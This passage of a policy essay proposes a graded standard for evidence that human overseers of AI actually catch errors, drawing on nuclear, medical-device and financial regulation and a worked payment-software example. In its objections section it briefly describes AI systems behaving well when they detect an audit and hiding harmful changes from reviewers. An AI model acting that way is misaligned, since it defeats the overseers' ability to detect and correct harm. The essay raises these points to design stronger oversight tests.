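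The company seeking approval chooses its measures and criteria before the test. It measures what happens to the plant, how the crew performs its tasks, how well operators understand the situation and how heavy their workload is. Some of these measures decide whether the design passes, and the others help explain problems. For example, if the safety analysis assumes that operators will isolate a leak within 30 minutes, a crew that takes 35 minutes has failed, however well it understood the leak. The company has to resolve any such failure before the NRC can accept the design.

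This method improves on the medical-device method by basing the time limit on the harm the crew has to prevent and by timing the crew until someone has completed the action. NUREG-0711 also keeps the test from being too easy by excluding people who helped design the control room from the test crews. It asks for a margin of error because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test.

The main weakness is again the small number of people tested. NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews, and crews are scarce. If eight crews all handle an accident correctly, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above 69%. Running more scenarios with the same eight crews would test more kinds of accident but would show little about how other crews perform. The dispute over automation in control rooms lasted for years partly because the central experiment had only eight crews.

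Crews in a validation test also know that something is likely to go wrong. The test can show that they can handle a failure they expect, but not that they would notice an unexpected one during a quiet night shift. The company chooses the scenarios and the NRC reviews them, but neither can include a failure that nobody has thought of.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers have disclosed more about how much people review than about how well they do it. For example, people at Anthropic review about 50 flagged session records a week, but Apollo Research knew of no published test of how many problems such reviewers catch.

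The one hit rate Anthropic has published for human review is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that its paid testers blocked. It published the figure while replacing most of those human approvals with a classifier, a decision the low rate supported. A company that still depended on its reviewers would have less reason to publish such a result. If publication is voluntary, companies will tend to leave out the oversight arrangements they have no plans to replace, which is a reason to require the measurement in advance.

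Even that disclosure would fall short under the NRC's approach, because Anthropic did not report a pass mark set in advance. OpenAI has disclosed something closer to the time measure used for nuclear plants. In the 2026 incident described earlier, its agent ran for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. A regulator could compare that delay with a limit if OpenAI or the regulator had set one for how long such an agent may run. One incident doesn't show how long a stop usually takes or how often problems go unnoticed.

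The table compares the evidence expected under the three sets of rules. The nuclear and medical-device columns are based on the regulators' guidance. Companies can take a different approach from that guidance if they justify it.

| Evidence | EU AI Act | US medical devices | US nuclear control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Technical documentation, including an assessment of oversight measures | Analysis of users, critical tasks and possible mistakes | Analysis of tasks, staffing, controls and procedures |
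| Training records | Deployers must appoint trained, competent overseers | Test participants receive the training that real users would | Operators need a licence; the training programme is part of the review |
| User tests | None named in Article 14; the draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias | At least 15 people per user group, on all critical tasks | Crews in a realistic simulator; no minimum number |
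| Performance thresholds | None in Article 14 | No numerical pass mark; the manufacturer justifies the remaining risk | Pass/fail criteria that the applicant sets in advance |
| Field monitoring | Providers and deployers monitor the system; no required hit rate for overseers | Manufacturers report serious incidents | The plant monitors human performance after the design enters use |
| Independent review | Outside assessors for some systems; most Annex III providers assess themselves | The FDA reviews the test for devices that need its clearance or approval | NRC staff review the methods and results |

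## A graded evidence standard for oversight claims

The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says a regulator can verify this ability no better than a client can.

This proposed standard is meant to close that gap. No regulator has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for discussion. A company would first state exactly what it expects its overseers to achieve. It would then need stronger evidence the more harm a failure could do. The UK health body NICE already takes a similar approach to digital health products. Its *Classification of digital health technologies* sorts products into tiers by potential risk, and the evidence a product needs depends on its tier.

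### The claim form

Nobody can test the claim "our engineers review every change", because it leaves out what the engineers should catch and how often. A developer or deployer would complete a claim form before collecting any evidence. The form starts from a template by Gaube and colleagues for recording the task, its risks, the overseers' authority and the ways they can intervene. When they applied the template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave problems to the other. The claim form adds a pass mark, which the template doesn't require.

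Suppose an AI agent proposes changes to the software a company uses to send its customers' payments, and an engineer approves or rejects each change. The company might complete the form like this.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A faulty change pays the wrong amount or the wrong person |
| Error types | Removed safeguards (such as the check against paying twice), wrong amounts, wrong recipients |
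| Overseers | The 60 engineers who maintain the payment software |
| Workload | About 1,000 changes per engineer per year, and never more than 10 a day |
| Comparator | An automatic reviewer (an AI model that checks code) working alone |
| Required hit rate | At least 80% |
| False-alarm limit | At most 5% |
| Time to stop the harm | Any time before approval; afterwards, the company can recall a wrong payment for one day |

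The company worked out the required hit rate from the harm it could accept. It expects 60,000 changes a year, and an audit found a payment fault in one in 200 past changes, which implies 300 faults a year. It can afford to fix 60 of them after they reach customers, so the engineers must catch the other 240, or 80%. The false-alarm limit allows about 3,000 mistaken rejections a year, each of which delays useful work.

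The error types have to be specific. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a test with planted errors measures detection only of the types the tester planted.

The workload entry should cover the busiest day as well as the average. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts for a team that can review about 50 a week, a backlog that would take almost two years to clear. If overseers monitor a system instead of approving its actions, the time entry should also include how long it takes for an alert to go off, for someone to review it and for someone to fix the problem.

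*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the seminar behind Gaube and colleagues' definition. Participants suggested other things to measure, including an organisation's documentation and costs; overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload; how well support tools detect problems; how long a problem takes to resolve; and how the AI system performs with and without oversight. The last two bear most directly on whether oversight reduces harm, so they should help decide whether a claim passes. The others can help explain a failure. For example, if engineers miss faults, measuring their mental workload may show whether they had too much to do.

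### Three levels of evidence

The level of evidence required depends on the worst harm a missed error could plausibly cause and whether anyone could undo that harm. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Harm from a missed error | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Small and easy to undo | An agent books the wrong meeting room | A preregistered test with representative users |
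| Middle | Serious but recoverable, or small but permanent | An agent changes payment software | Planted errors at realistic prevalence, a lower confidence bound above the required hit rate, and a field comparison |
| Highest | Death, severe injury, or large-scale damage that nobody can undo | An AI system sets insulin doses | Independent replication, continuous live testing, and a second safeguard that does not depend on the overseer |

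At the lowest level, the company would register the error types, the number of participants and the pass mark before the test, and then report the result whatever it was. The participants should be the people who will do the job, or others with similar training. The measured hit rate would have to reach the required rate, with a margin of error of at most 15 percentage points. Twenty people who each face three errors could achieve that margin if all 60 errors were different.

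For the middle level, the company would plant errors during real work or a close copy of it, keeping the total share of errors within about three times the natural rate. The 95% interval for the hit rate would have to lie entirely above the required rate, and the interval for the false alarm rate entirely below the limit. The interval calculations have to account for repeated trials on the same people and errors. For the field comparison, the company would run the comparator on the same live work and record the harm that gets through.

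At the highest level, an independent team also repeats the test, using errors it chooses itself. The team would need good access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of outside audit for AI companies, warns that auditors at the lowest of its levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors collect direct evidence over several months and can detect when a company reports only its favourable test results.

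Continuous live testing can reveal a decline in oversight after the main test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors regularly check whether people understand research done by AI. If each check has a 25% chance of finding a problem, 17 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If each has only a 5% chance, it takes 90 checks. The same arithmetic applies to planted errors. But an overseer who catches 95% of errors would miss at least one of 17 more than half the time, so a single miss should lead to a closer look rather than an immediate shutdown.

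The second safeguard has to limit the harm even if the overseer approves everything, as a maximum dose built into an insulin pump would. A second doctor who reads the same AI-written summary would not qualify, because an omission in the summary could mislead both doctors.

### Borrowing from medicine and industrial safety

Medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the results are imprecise or inconsistent, if the studies may be biased or address a different question from the panel's, or if unfavourable studies seem to be missing.

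The rule about the lower confidence bound comes from this system. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of steroids for pneumonia, which prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients (95% interval 6 to 52). If a panel decides that the smallest worthwhile benefit is 5 deaths prevented, the whole interval is above that threshold and the rating stands. If it chooses 10, part of the interval is below the threshold and the panel lowers the rating. Because the choice of threshold can change the rating, a company should have to set its required hit rate before it sees any results.

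GRADE fits oversight less well in other respects. It starts randomised trials at a higher rating, but a randomised experiment with students and frequent errors may reveal less about oversight at work than an unrandomised live test with planted errors. An AI system may also change every month, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, two people can reasonably reach different ratings from the same evidence. Guideline panels can accept that, but a company facing a legal requirement needs a more predictable rule.

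Functional safety, the engineering of equipment that must work to prevent accidents, offers a reason to require the second safeguard. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels by how much the equipment must reduce a risk. Sometimes the safety function includes a person who must respond to an alarm. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, says that engineers typically assume this person will fail one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the rate may fall to one in 100, but no lower. A hazard that needs a thousandfold reduction in risk therefore also needs protection that doesn't rely on the operator. If the operator fails one time in ten and an independent device fails one time in 100, both fail together one time in 1,000.

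The guidance on safety alarms also tells companies to state and verify the workload and performance they claim for operators. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts an alarm and its operator as a safety instrumented system once a company claims they reduce a risk more than tenfold. The claim form and the three levels apply similar ideas to AI.

A company should not use the one-in-ten failure rate itself for AI oversight. That rate describes a trained operator who hears an alarm and follows a simple written procedure, while someone overseeing an AI system may have to judge without an alarm whether anything is wrong. Anthropic's testers failed to block 86% of dangerous commands. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether even companies that run industrial plants do enough to ensure that operators succeed 90% of the time,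 since someone may have disabled the alarm or the operator may not know what to do.

### Evidence that is never enough alone

A company would need a stop button and training records at every level, but these alone would never be enough. Uber's safety driver had a working brake and had passed her tests, but she did not prevent the fatal crash.

Approval rates and confidence are also poor evidence, and UK financial firms provide an example close to the payment system. Many have a change advisory board, a committee that approves major technology changes. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that these boards approved more than 90% of the major changes it reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. The law firm Osborne Clarke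 reports that most firms were confident that they could assess and approve such changes, but that the FCA's wider findings did not support their confidence.

Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports more than 13,767 incidents caused by changes, 14% of which affected customers. Still, the approval rate doesn't prove that the boards were careless, because staff may have fixed most problems before submitting a change, and major changes are more complicated.

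A single small study would not be enough either. If 12 engineers catch 11 of 12 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident only that the true hit rate is above about 66%. The result could justify a larger test but not a claim of an 80% hit rate.

### When evidence expires

A test result applies to particular people overseeing a particular system, so it should expire when the company adopts a new model, changes the interface, raises the workload above the figure on the claim form or assigns different staff. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators caught far fewer wrong answers after the model had more training. *Frontier AI Auditing* also treats audit conclusions as temporary, and at its third level a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes.

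Some developers update their models every few weeks, too often to run a full test each time. At the middle level, the old result could remain valid for up to three months after an update while the developer collects results from newly planted errors. At the highest level, the developer would tell the independent team about each update and increase the rate of live testing until it had enough new results.

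Evidence should also expire after a year even if nothing has changed, because people lose skills they don't use. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients may have contributed to the drop.

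Better automation may make this problem worse. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. But its staff stop practising, and when the checker first fails they detect only 21.5%. An organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it fails. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a company that relies on people as a backup should test them without the automatic checker.

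US nuclear regulators require reactor operators to practise regularly. To keep an active licence, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job. A similar rule could require people who oversee AI to check a minimum number of cases without help.

### The payment system, from claim to verdict

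A wrong payment can seriously harm a customer, but the company can recall or refund it, so the claim belongs at the middle level. The company registers its plan and tests the engineers over six months of normal work. It writes 40 different faults. Ten of them remove a safeguard, because a quarter of the faults in its audit were of this type. Six engineers receive each fault, and each engineer sees four planted faults among about 500 real changes. The planted faults raise the share of faulty changes from 0.5% to about 1.3%.

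The release system discards every planted change, even if an engineer approves it. To limit the damage from real faults during the test, the company also caps how much newly changed code can pay out each day. The automatic reviewer checks the same changes, but the engineers can't see its results.

| | Removed safeguards caught | Other faults caught | All faults caught | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
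| Engineers | 36 of 60 | 168 of 180 | 204 of 240 (85%) | 3% |
| Automatic reviewer | 54 of 60 | 138 of 180 | 192 of 240 (80%) | 3% |
| Either one | 56 of 60 | 172 of 180 | 228 of 240 (95%) | 5.5% |

The engineers' hit rate of 85% is above the required 80%, but the claim fails because the lower bound of the 95% interval is below 80%. The 240 trials are not independent, since each engineer saw four faults and each fault went to six engineers. The company assumed in its plan that differences between engineers account for a tenth of the variation in results, and differences between faults for another tenth. On that assumption, the trials give only about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the interval runs from 79% to 91%. If all 240 trials were independent, the interval would start at 80.5% and the claim would pass.

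The false-alarm rate passes because its interval ends at 4.4%, even though the 30,000 real changes provide only as much information as about 590 independent ones, since only 60 people reviewed them. There is also no sign that the planted faults were much easier to catch than real ones. At a hit rate of 85%, the engineers would be expected to miss about 22 of roughly 150 real faults, and customers and staff later found 24. Some real faults may still be undiscovered.

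The regulator rejects the claim but lets the company continue with the payment cap. The cap keeps the harm small and easy to undo, so the arrangement needs only the lowest level of evidence, which this test provides.

The company could repeat the same test to remove the cap, but it would have only about a 40% chance of passing if the engineers' true hit rate is 85%. Improving the arrangement is more promising. The engineers missed 40% of the removed safeguards, while the automatic reviewer missed only 10%. Letting the automatic reviewer block any change would push false alarms above the limit, so the company lets it block only changes that affect a safeguard. This rule would have raised the number of faults caught from 204 to 224 (93%). Because the company designed the rule after seeing these results, it has to run the test again with new faults.

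### Objections to the standard

Small firms could struggle with the cost. A company with three overseers can't run the payment company's test and would need an outside audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at its lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, though those audits cover much more than one oversight arrangement. The supplier of an AI product could spread the cost by testing overseers from many customers at once, since fifty firms with three overseers each would provide 150 participants. Each firm would then have to show that its staff, interface and workload match those in the test, and plant a few errors of its own to check whether its overseers are much worse than average.

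A small firm could also qualify for a lower level by reducing the possible harm, for example by delaying an action until someone can reverse it. A firm that can do neither would have no good evidence that its overseers prevent serious harm, and its small size does not reduce the harm to a customer.

Fairness is harder to test because people disagree about the right answer. Participants in the seminar on human oversight warned that oversight may face impossibility results like those for fairness, where some definitions can't all be satisfied at once. They also concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight involves a value judgment. The claim form can't settle such a dispute, but it can require a company to state which definition it uses and who chose it. If experts disagree about some cases, the company could score only those they agree on and report how many it left out.

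Some unfairness is also invisible in a single decision. Suppose a hiring system invites 40% of men and 30% of women to interview, although the two groups are equally qualified. Someone who reviews one application at a time may see nothing wrong, but out of 400 men and 400 women, the system would invite 160 men and 120 women. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring fairness between groups across many decisions. A company could test this oversight by putting skewed figures into a copy of the monitoring display and measuring how long the overseer takes to object.

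Planted errors also can't cover every way an AI agent might fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures before deployment, because its developers built it to handle many tasks without step-by-step instructions. Having outsiders write some of the planted errors would cover more failures, but not all of them. This is another reason to require a second safeguard at the highest level, such as a cap on payments, which limits the loss even from a fault nobody anticipated.

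Tests are also less reliable if the AI system behaves differently during them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Planting errors avoids part of this problem because the tester writes the errors, so the result doesn't depend on the AI system making mistakes during the test. But if the system behaves well whenever it detects an audit, the company will underestimate how often the system causes harm. A system trying to get a harmful change approved might also hide it better than the tester hid the planted errors. At the highest level, the independent team should therefore include people and AI models whose task is to get harmful changes past the overseers, and the company should report the hit rate on those attempts separately.

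Finally, a high bar could lead companies to remove overseers who do some good. An overseer who catches 60% of harmful actions would fail an 80% requirement but still prevent a great deal of harm. GRADE deals with a similar problem by having panels with low-certainty evidence normally make a conditional recommendation instead of a strong one (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*). Similarly, a company whose claim fails could keep its overseers but would have to limit the harm by other means, as the payment company did with its cap.

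Some companies might still decide that overseers aren't worth paying for if they don't count towards a safety claim. The standard should therefore also apply to removing overseers. A company that wants to replace them with an automatic check would have to show, with evidence at the same level, that the change doesn't allow more harm.
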